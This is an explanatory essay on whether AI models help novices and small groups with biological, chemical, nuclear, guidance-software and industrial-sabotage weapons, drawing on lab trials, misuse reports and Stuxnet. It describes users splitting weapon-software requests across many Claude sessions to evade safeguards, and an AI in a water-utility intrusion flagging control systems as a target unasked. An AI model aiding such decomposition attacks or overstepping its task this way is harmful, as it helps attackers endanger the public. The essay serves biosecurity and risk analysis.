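Some readers took the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill stops beginners. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, reanalyzed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and suggests that much of the trouble began before hands-on skill became the obstacle.

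Before starting the cloning work at the bench, each participant had to choose the right parts from a set and the right method of joining them, which a person can work out on a screen. According to the original count, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 finished. Most of them seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it.

But many had hedged by requesting several options. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right parts but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

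The 41% figure probably overstates how well the average beginner would do, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the other 31 would have done with a good plan. Still, about half of those who requested materials ended with a plan that would have failed regardless of their manual skill. The models often contributed to these bad plans. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with models made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to get to the right materials.

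This finding weakens both sides' arguments. Better models can fix wrong advice, so the trial is weaker evidence for a lasting skill barrier than it first appeared. But the trial used newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey had questioned, and beginners evidently did not end up with the same information in their notebooks that a specialist can get from a model in a careful conversation.

### A good check that did not help much

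If physical work is hard to combine because it is hard to check, beginners in this trial should have struggled to tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues think they did, and suggest this as one reason why models that beat experts in written tests gave so little help in the laboratory, but they didn't measure it directly. The explanation is consistent with the notebooks, in which 27 people were still following a wrong plan when they stopped, and with surveys taken during the trial. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think that the models helped less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The model users had apparently learned that some of the advice was bad, though it is harder to identify which advice is bad.

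However, cloning also presents a problem for the explanation. Participants could send their product to an outside company and get an accurate reading within 24 hours, the kind of check that laboratory work usually lacks. If quick, reliable checks make work easy to piece together, cloning should have been one of the easier tasks, but fewer than one in five people finished it. Far more people completed cell culture, which had no such check and took half of the model group about a month.

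One reason may be that the check came late. Participants had to complete most of the task before they had anything to send, so those whose earlier steps had produced nothing couldn't use the check at all. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, it was closer to a test of the whole task than to a check on each part.

The result also took some skill to read, because participants had to compare what it showed they had made with the target and work out what had gone wrong. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only "partially informative". The cloning check was fairly quick, but it may have been only partly informative for a beginner.

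A failed check also doesn't supply a better plan. A person who repeats the same wrong combination at the bench will fail again, however fast the results come back. A programmer with a failed test is usually better off, because they can get a replacement from a model straight away.

These explanations are reasonable, but they came after the result. Someone defending the role of checks could find an explanation for any task, and one that fits both an easy task and a hard one has barely been tested. Comparing the tasks is also risky because they started at different times and some were open only to people who had finished others. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary the check. Researchers could, for example, have everyone bake bread, then give half the participants their results the next day and the other half two weeks later.

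### Three tasks that nobody had to join

The trial did not measure recombination. For safety, the organisers kept the tasks in the "core sequence" separate, and supplied what participants needed for virus production instead of having them use what they had made in cloning. Participants who finished the sequence had therefore completed three exercises, although its name suggests that they carried one product from task to task.

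So the 5.2% figure covers only faults within the parts, not clashes between them. It also excludes obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the organisers did. On these grounds, a real project would go worse than the trial.

In other ways, a determined group might do better than the trial's participants. The participants had eight weeks and could not study at home or ask another person for help, while such a group could take years and hire someone. Many participants also made little use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls the result very informative in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But he warns that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the world, because people take time to learn to use them and others build tools on top of them. He also says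 that the result lowered several people's estimates of the current risk. Lowering them somewhat seems right, but the 5.2% is not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a weapon.

### Much larger gains on a screen

Beginners gained far more from models released around the same time when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience a range of difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had models. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The team's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio; the share of correct answers rose about three and a half times. Beginners with models beat experts working without them on three of the four tests for which the team had expert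 results.

The comparable estimate in the laboratory was 1.4 times. The two trials differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the quality of the models can't explain most of the gap. Some of it probably arises because a correct answer completes an exam question, while participants who get a correct instruction still have to carry it out. The largest gain came on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78.

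A model adds little for someone who already has the right document. On one long design task, the organisers gave both groups the scientific paper that the task was based on. The models gave no measurable help, and the people without them scored slightly higher.

The trial also recorded how sure participants were of their answers, which makes it the best available evidence on whether beginners can judge what they are told. Participants were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% certain, their average score was about 0.45 with models and about 0.35 without, so their judgement was better with models but still poor. If a project needed three answers, each with a 45% chance of being right, all three would be right about 9% of the time.

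Beginners also made the opposite mistake of trusting the models too little. The models working alone often scored higher than beginners who were using them, and people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Some participants must have seen a correct answer and chosen a different one. In a laboratory, that mistake can waste weeks, and the person may never find out which answer was wrong.

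### Ten employees at Los Alamos

A smaller trial shows how failed work can pass a laboratory check. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model. The work took three days, and everyone could try twice. Three of the five without the model reached the end of the procedure, as did four of the five with it.

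A difference of one person is not statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge. They also helped participants who got stuck, which would hide some of the difference if models are most useful at those moments.

Each day had its own pass mark, based mainly on whether the bacteria had grown. Seven people eventually passed all three days, one of them by combining days from both attempts. A final test used an instrument to check for the product itself and found it in only five of the seven samples. The two people whose samples had no detectable product, one from each group, would otherwise have thought they had succeeded. The daily checks were quick and cheap, but they relied mainly on growth, which is only an indirect sign of the product.

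The team also saw wrong advice that was much less troublesome. In an earlier version of the study, participants used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and they repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused them, but they knew at once that something was wrong, whereas bad advice does most damage when people can follow it without difficulty.

### What a diagnosis is worth

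When someone's laboratory work keeps failing, an AI model may help more by explaining the cause than by supplying instructions, which is the kind of help people usually imagine.

Suppose a brewer has a sour batch, exactly one of ten steps is at fault, and each new attempt takes five weeks. If the brewer has no idea which step it is and changes one per batch, finding it takes 5.5 batches on average, or about 27 weeks. Now suppose a friend who hears what happened can name the faulty step 60% of the time. The brewer tries the friend's suggestion first and, if it is wrong, works through the other nine steps. Although the friend is often wrong, the average falls to three batches, or 15 weeks.

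If the brewer doesn't know which of the ten steps failed, improving the instructions for one of them at random has a one in ten chance of addressing the right step. Even then, better instructions may not help, because the original instructions for cleaning the tubing were probably fine and the brewer just didn't clean it well enough.

Instructions for common tasks are available in books and videos. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which also suggests that people can learn some hands-on skill by watching. But no book explains why a particular batch went bad. Before AI models, a person needed an experienced colleague for that, as the Soviet factory did.

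The on-screen trial offers some support. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with a model's help were about 37 percentage points more likely to contain the correction of a major error, with a plausible range of 6 to 67 points. Explanations and independent research were no more common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the gain than explaining things does. However, 35% of participants rated explanations as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% chose error detection. Another AI model did the classifying, and an error in a written answer is much easier to find than one in a tube of clear liquid.

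However, the number of pictures that people uploaded in the Active Site trial had no visible relation to their success at cell culture. If the models' diagnoses were very valuable, people who uploaded more pictures should have done better. The models of 2025 may have read pictures poorly, or the people having the most trouble may have uploaded the most pictures, which would hide a benefit.

Later tests of models suggest that diagnosis is still only half solved. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories. They gave AI agents everything the laboratory knew at the time and asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A hint of one sentence showed that they had the necessary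 knowledge and hadn't applied it. An experienced user could supply that hint and a beginner probably couldn't, so this weakness may hold back beginners most. (The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, and another choice may sometimes have been just as good.)

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw results. Its premise is that earlier tests used charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work produces many failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model's score on the earlier tests may therefore overstate how well it can diagnose problems in messy results.

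Better models won't remove two limits on diagnosis. First, somebody has to notice a failure before asking about it, and the two people at Los Alamos whose samples contained no product didn't know there was anything to ask about. Second, a friend who hears only that "it went sour" can do little, and a useful diagnosis may require an account of all ten steps. Anyone hiding a goal, as in a decomposition attack, is trying not to give that account.

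### Waiting for a trial with newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a hands-on trial with that year's models. Such trials are slow to arrange. Righetti writes that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models while it was running. He would like to see one about every six months.

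For now the evidence is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled poorly written questions better. Their counts allow a rough estimate of how much this might matter. If all 60 people who requested materials for cloning had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have finished instead of 12. That would be a large improvement, but the 41% is probably too high, so the true figure might be lower. Even with 25 successes, about two-thirds of the group would have failed to finish cloning, which was only one of the three core tasks.

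Professional scientists have had a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Two of the three organisations sell AI, so they had little reason to play down its usefulness.

The next trial could also close the largest gap in the last one by asking participants to use what they made in each task as the starting material for the next. The organisers would need a series of tasks that is harmless throughout, such as brewing.

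## Weapons that are partly software and partly physical

A brewer can use a program to hold a kettle at a set temperature by switching the heater on and off. The programmer first tests it on a simulated kettle, a few lines of code that calculate how quickly the water warms, and runs through a thousand brewing days in a minute. The program passes every test but scorches the brew in the real kettle. The real thermometer hangs in the coolest corner and responds late, so the program leaves the heater on too long. The simulation assumed a perfect thermometer, so the programmer discovered the problem only by ruining a batch of beer.

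A rule that code is easier to assemble than physical parts can't classify a weapon that is both. If ease of assembly depends on how well the pieces fit and how easily they can be checked, software that has to move or break something should be nearly as slow to test as the thing itself, and some physical work should be easier to piece together than other physical work.

### One cult, two programmes

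Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons programmes had the same leader and funding. The biological programme apparently harmed nobody, but the chemical programme produced the nerve gas sarin, which the group used in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

Richard Danzig thought that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, but CNAS quotes him as saying that with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Bleek draws the same contrast a little more cautiously.

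Baking shows why this might be so. Vinegar and baking soda fizz in much the same way in any kitchen, but a sourdough starter is alive and changes with the flour, the warmth of the room and how recently the baker fed it. Contamination can also grow in a starter, because a little of the wrong yeast multiplies, whereas a few grains of salt in the sugar do not. Chemical ingredients are therefore closer to standard parts than living ones are, since they will usually still match their labels next month.

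But Danzig's condition, "appropriately trained", matters a great deal. The head of the biological programme was a virologist trying to grow bacteria, so the cult's results may partly reflect whom it had recruited. Danzig's report also gives a simpler reason for the chemical programme's success, that the necessary equipment and materials were easy to buy. This made the parts easier to obtain, but it is little evidence of how hard they were to combine. The cult also made small amounts of several other chemical agents, but its attempts to kill individuals with them mostly failed. Bleek warns against generalising from one case, especially one this strange.

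Exaggerated reporting and fear of discovery also affected both programmes. Senior members overstated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, and tests often produce false passes when the person reporting the result wants the credit. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team judged the police "remarkably lax", but even occasional police attention repeatedly set the work back.

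### Nuclear skill that leaves with the designers

Nothing in a nuclear weapon is alive, and much of the physics is in textbooks. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the main difficulty to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

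MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on knowledge embodied in people. If the work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the weapons, and a country that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original invention. They thought even a ban on nuclear tests could lead to the loss of some of this knowledge.

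MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence concerns copying, and they summarise it in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on the project, and it ended up with a significantly different design. Both countries were copying a single working design rather than joining fragments from several sources.

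Lack of skill explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Nobody can say how long the copying would have taken otherwise. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. The evidence from the Soviet anthrax programme has the same weakness.

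Computer simulation can replace some of the testing. By 1995 an American program for designing nuclear weapons could run to a million lines of code and needed the world's most powerful supercomputers. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement. But they were not neutral, since few experts will say that a computer could replace their judgement, and computers have improved enormously since then.

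A more lasting limit is that somebody has to check the simulation. A simulation sometimes passes designs that would fail, and the most direct way to measure this false pass rate is to compare its predictions with real explosions. When the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, it had the records of about a thousand tests to compare against, whereas a newcomer has none. Simulation can therefore save an experienced maker many further trials, but it can't replace the trials needed to show whether its predictions are right.

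A nuclear test also exposes the maker, because instruments around the world detect the explosion. Secrecy is difficult even without a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American intelligence still followed South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail.

### Guidance software and the test flight

AI models have already helped people write software for conventional weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report includes six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people who already understood the hardware and had access to it used Claude to develop software for weapons. They split the work across many sessions to conceal its purpose, so these were decomposition attacks by people well placed to combine the pieces.

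The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for a rocket. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another reviewing that code and a third doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group then fired a rocket in a test that appears to have failed, and its members returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

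The group had far less information about what went wrong than a programmer has after a failed test. The fault could have been in the code, in the rocket or in the way the two fitted together, and the group couldn't fly the same rocket again with one line of code changed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. But the group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, without Claude, so banning its accounts did not remove its easiest way to check its work.

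The Russian group that worked on drones, probably a small team of freelancers, was developing software for a swarm that could choose and attack targets without human approval. It tested the software in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A test on a board shows whether the code runs on that hardware, but not how the swarm would perform in wind or against an enemy.

In one of the Chinese cases, which involved no flying hardware, the user took a program for planning attacks on air defences through 12 versions. The program calculated how well jamming would work against an opponent's radars. Such a program can run without an error and still be wrong about the radars. The programmer can check the arithmetic in seconds, but is unlikely to have one of the opponent's radars to test the results against.

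Part of the difficulty is obtaining components. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft enquiries for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane, which makes this kind of work particularly hard to detect. Claude helped with obtaining physical parts, but a supplier still has to deliver them.

### What the drone simulations measured

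Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published alongside the misuse report, tested five models on flight software for a small simulated drone. In the main task, a model wrote the code, flew the drone, studied the kinds of records an engineer would collect from a test flight, and revised the code. It had 12 flights per trial.

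| Setting | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3, an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 1.6% |

The percentages are the share of flights that reached the target. No model succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

Opus 5, the most successful model, wrote a small simulation of the drone and tested its code there before using up a flight. None of the other models did this, and Anthropic suspects that it mattered most. Opus 5 also changed only about 9% of its code between flights, compared with 25% for Claude Mythos Preview. Smaller changes make it easier to tell which edit helped or caused a fault. Five models are too few, though, to separate the effects of these habits from general ability.

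Anthropic says that for engineering that has to work on a battlefield, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware", and it expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. It also cites the real cases as evidence that people already use models successfully for such work. That seems fair for writing software, but the only live test in those cases apparently failed.

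The simulations may also understate what people can do. The models had no internet access and no human partner, and Anthropic thinks these would have fixed many of the weaker models' mistakes. But the simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape. A real opponent also changes its jamming and camouflage, so the results of even a successful field trial can go out of date.

### Malware that has to break a machine

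Ordinary intrusions stay within computers, where an attacker can practise on copies. But Stuxnet, a worm that became public in 2010, had to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Iran was using to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a teaching case for law students, reprints a New York Times investigation that attributes the worm to the United States and Israel. The investigation relies largely on unnamed officials and notes that the United States had never admitted using such weapons.

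According to these officials, the work started with a program that mapped how the plant's computers controlled the machines. The developers then needed centrifuges to test the worm on. Libya had surrendered centrifuges of the same origin as the plant's when it gave up its own nuclear programme, and the Americans used them to build a replica of part of Natanz and run destructive tests. They spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff wouldn't work out what they were for. Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran’s atomic woes* (2011) relays an earlier New York Times report that Israel had also tested the worm on nearly identical centrifuges at its Dimona complex. "To check out the worm, you have to know the machines," one American told the newspaper.

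The worm was software that could be copied for free, but the decisive test of whether it worked required real centrifuges. Each destructive test used up a centrifuge of a kind that few organisations in the world could have obtained.

Stuxnet also hid the failures it caused from the plant's operators. It recorded normal readings and sent them to the control room during an attack, while the machines were being damaged. No two attacks were exactly alike, which made the cause harder to find. Iran's engineers could reasonably suspect bad parts or their own mistakes.

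The tests on a replica of Natanz did not catch every error in the worm. In 2010 it spread from an engineer's computer to the internet because a coding error kept it from detecting that it had left the plant. The replica was useful for learning what the worm did to centrifuges but poorly suited to testing how it behaved elsewhere.

### How much the physical target protects

It is uncertain whether all this effort achieved much. The New York Times reported that the last attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of about 5,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group whose analysis D'Ascanio also reprints, found Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the loss of about 1,000 machines but noted that Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. The newspaper dates the losses to the summer of 2010, but the institute dates them to around the start of that year.

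Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell researcher, estimates in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that Stuxnet delayed Iran by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Intelligence was the main expense. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down, so an attacker can't steal it from a computer and needs people on the ground. Lindsay likewise concluded in a 2013 article on Stuxnet that such attacks are harder than most people assume because turning code into a weapon is complex.

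Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, disagrees. In *To kill a centrifuge*, he argues that attacks on machinery don't require a state's resources, and that others will learn from Stuxnet. Who is right depends partly on the attacker's goal. Switching off the power is enough to stop a brewery for a day, but an attacker who wants to spoil every tenth bottle without the brewer noticing has to know the brewery well. Stuxnet attempted the second kind of sabotage, so the resources it took are a poor guide to what the first kind requires.

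Recent attempts with AI fit Slayton's account better, although there are few of them. In 2026, security companies examined malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* concludes that the malware was generated with a language model, that its code was broken, and that it showed little or no knowledge of how the plants work. CyberScoop also reports errors that probably came from AI. Better models would write better code, but the malware's developer apparently had no plant to test it on and might not have noticed a mistake that looked plausible.

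Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026) describes a more capable attacker, who used Claude and OpenAI's models in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) adds that the AI identified a link to the control systems as a valuable target, although the attacker had not told it to look for one. AI made the search easier, but the attempts to log in failed, so the attacker never reached the stage where knowledge of pumps and valves would have mattered.

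Models are improving at the part before that stage. The AI Security Institute has a practice range called Cooling Tower, built around industrial controls. Mythos Preview could not complete it at first, though the institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems. A newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's report *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. But the range is a simulation, so it can only confirm what its builders put into it, and a real plant has its own pipes, wear and quirks.

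### The domains side by side

The table below compares seven domains on five questions. E marks a cell based on trials, documented cases or well-established facts, sometimes only one. J marks a cell based on a judgement drawn from how the work is done.

The third question has the weakest answers because hardly anyone has measured false pass rates. The entries in the chemical row are all judgements because most of the evidence comes from a single cult. The last question is separate from the others because its importance depends on whether the tester needs secrecy. For someone working in secret, a test that attracts attention may be too dangerous to run, however quick and reliable it is.

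| Domain | Do parts have clear interfaces? | How fast is a check? | How often does it wrongly pass? | Can the maker localise faults? | Does testing expose the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | Mostly, through shared standards (E) | Seconds for most parts (E) | Seldom for one part, more often where parts meet (J) | Usually within hours (J) | No (J) |
| Intrusions into live networks | Mostly, with public tools (E) | Seconds for a login (J) | Seldom for a login, often for going unnoticed (J) | Less easily, since the target can't be reset (J) | Yes, sometimes within minutes (E) |
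| Malware against machinery | Yes in the code, poorly at the plant (E) | Slow where it needs replica machines (J) | Unknown, but Stuxnet's tests missed a serious error (E) | Well in code, poorly in a distant plant (J) | Little on a replica, more on the target (J) |
| Weapons with guidance software | Clear in code, less so between code and hardware (J) | Minutes in simulation, far longer in the field (J) | Often, if the simulation is simple (J) | Well in simulation, poorly after a failed flight (J) | Outdoor trials can (J) |
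| Chemical weapons | Fairly clear, with ingredients of known purity (J) | Faster than in biology (J) | Less often than in biology, given good instruments (J) | Better than in biology (J) | Accidents and releases can (J) |
| Biological weapons and most wet-lab work | Few, and written methods leave things out (E) | Often days to months (E) | Sometimes, as in two of seven final samples at Los Alamos (E) | Poorly, even for professionals (E) | Not reliably, since police overlooked Aum's releases (E) |
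| Nuclear weapons | Partly, but copying still took years (E) | Fast in simulation, very slow for a full test (J) | Unknown for a simulation without past test data (J) | Hard after a full test (J) | Yes, an explosion registers worldwide (E) |

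## Cheaper and faster testing of physical work

The checks in the biology row of that table are slow and unreliable partly because of today's equipment, which is improving. Better tools could make each step more likely to succeed, shorten each check, lower the false pass rate, or make it easier to find which step failed. Automated laboratories, computer prediction and AI diagnosis each affect a different mix of these factors. If they improve enough, physical work could lose much of its disadvantage compared with software.

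### Laboratories run by machines

A cloud laboratory is a laboratory that customers use remotely. They send instructions through software, robots carry them out, and the data come back the same way. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes such laboratories as fully automated and modular, with AI agents that help with the analysis.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a large trial of this arrangement. The aim was to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, machines at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds the machines tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell to 40% below the best earlier result.

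A robot dispenses liquid the same way every time, so fewer steps should fail through careless handling. It can also run thousands of checks at once, so the maker waits for a handful of rounds instead of thousands of separate results. But OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had a computer and the relevant papers, it still took three rounds and two months to set the record, or about three weeks a round. The model's part of each round took about an hour, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

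The team had also picked a task whose results were unusually easy to check. The protein glows green, so a machine can quickly measure how much of it a mixture has made. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is normally a "hard-hard problem", meaning that a solution is hard both to find and to verify. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can improve physical work quickly when the check is clear and runs in parallel, but it provides little evidence about most laboratory work, which has no such check.

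In an earlier project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a routine molecular cloning method, which became 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. Most beginners in the Active Site trial failed at cloning. A much more efficient method should tolerate more handling errors, though it wouldn't help anyone who had chosen the wrong parts.

### What the staff still did

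People at Ginkgo still had to improve the protocols and handle the chemicals, and OpenAI says that such practical details need experienced operators. A program checked each design before it ran and rejected any that the machines couldn't carry out. Much like the editing tool that flags a missing bracket, the program couldn't catch a bad instruction if it was possible to carry out.

One impossible instruction still reached the laboratory. When the team gave GPT-5 some new ingredients, it included so many that the amount of water came out negative. The technicians noticed and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. The fix was sensible, but it required someone who understood what the design was for. A customer who had misled the staff about the purpose of an order couldn't count on the same help.

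The results may not carry over to other work either. OpenAI tested only one protein in one production system. Most mixtures of this kind also make much more protein in a test tube than in the small wells of a plate, so the recipe that works best in a plate may need to be changed at the next stage.

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes a broader objection in *Tacit Knowledge*, writing that drug companies already run automated systems, but experts have to painstakingly calibrate each one for a particular workflow and then do it again for the next. Similarly, a bread machine bakes well only the kinds of loaf its maker tuned it for.

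The first user of a procedure does most of the work of calibrating it, as happened with the drug test that Niepel's consortium worked out. Automation will probably reach common procedures first and unusual ones last, because many customers share the cost of setting up the common ones. Common procedures are already cheap to buy. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to researchers anywhere in March 2026, with runs starting at $39. It also reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots, due to open by 2030.

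Automating part of a process can make it much more reliable, but the remaining manual steps limit the gain. Suppose a process has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and no checks along the way. It works 11% of the time. If machines raise seven of the steps to 99%, it works 48% of the time. Even if those seven steps never failed, the three that people still do by hand would limit the overall success rate to 51%.

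### Rejecting bad designs on a screen

Computer models that predict how a design will behave provide a quick, cheap check before slower physical testing. Protein design is now the best example of how much this can help. Designing a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, is a common task and often an early step towards a medicine.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do part of this work with reasoning and ordinary code. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026), GPT-6.2 proposed the protein shapes, a specialised program chose the building blocks, and two others filtered the candidates. A laboratory partner then made 322 of the designs and found that 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

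The computer filters accepted 322 designs, and the physical test rejected 287 of them. These figures don't give the filters' false pass rate, because measuring that would also require making and testing the designs the filters rejected. Generating more candidates takes little effort, but nobody knew which 35 were good until the laboratory had made and tested all 322.

Results also varied widely between targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. If each target received an equal share of the tests, a designer would need to make about ten designs for the easiest target and about 190 for the hardest to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

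If a product needed three new proteins, each with a 10.9% chance of working, a maker who could test them separately would have to make about 28 proteins on average. A maker who could test only the finished product would need an average of nearly 800 complete attempts.

Specialised tools did better than a general model. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for this purpose, reported a 19% success rate, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes a project at Anthropic in which Claude models ran such tools themselves for a day or two at a time, with no human input into the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%). Among those that Claude ranked first for their target, 49% did. (The studies used different targets and tests, so the percentages are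 only roughly comparable.)

These success rates are low compared with a programmer's, but much higher than in the recent past. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. Prediction has made each experiment much more likely to succeed, but the experiments are still necessary.

### Where prediction runs out

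The computer scores helped to rank designs for the same target but did little to predict whether a whole target would fail. On Claude's three least successful targets, only 4 of 210 designs bound, though the typical score for each target was between 0.68 and 0.70. A fourth target's typical score was only slightly higher, at 0.72, but 54 of its 90 designs bound.

Some failures had nothing to do with the designs. Another target clumped during testing, so 120 designs for it gave no usable result, and one of the two testing companies couldn't produce 61 of the proteins it received. The physical test is also imperfect, since the two companies, working separately, agreed on only 89% of the designs that both measured.

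Predictions work best for designs similar to those people have already measured. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's models reworked parts of existing antibodies instead of inventing new binders, 66% to 70% of the results still bound. Anthropic could choose a good scoring method because other researchers had published laboratory results for 3,532 earlier designs. A maker working on something unfamiliar, such as a newcomer to nuclear weapons with no past tests, has no such record.

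A score can also measure the wrong thing. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion by 43.7% to 27.8% on a computer benchmark, but nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. Even the laboratory result covers only binding. Faisal points out that a protein that binds may do nothing useful afterwards, and OpenAI has not yet tested that.

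### Reading a failed experiment

AI that reads photographs and measurements mainly helps people locate faults. If people use it at every step, it could also lower the false pass rate, but only for faults that leave some trace in the photographs.

The most cited evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote with specialists. Each question describes an experiment that went wrong or produced an odd result, often with a photograph, and the test-taker has to explain what happened. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that experts scored 22% on questions from their own specialities, the best teams of experts about 40%, and the best model of early 2025 about 45%.

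Models have improved since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model, released to a limited group in June 2026, beat every earlier model on three of four biology knowledge tests. Another SecureBio report describes an unreleased model that scored higher on the virology questions than any other model SecureBio had tested.

The marking is harsh, which partly explains the experts' low score. A question may offer ten possible answers, up to five of them right, and anyone who misses one gets no credit. But the format makes the task easier than real diagnosis. The right answers are on the list, and an expert has already chosen which photograph to include and which details of the procedure matter, which someone with a failed dish would have to do themselves.

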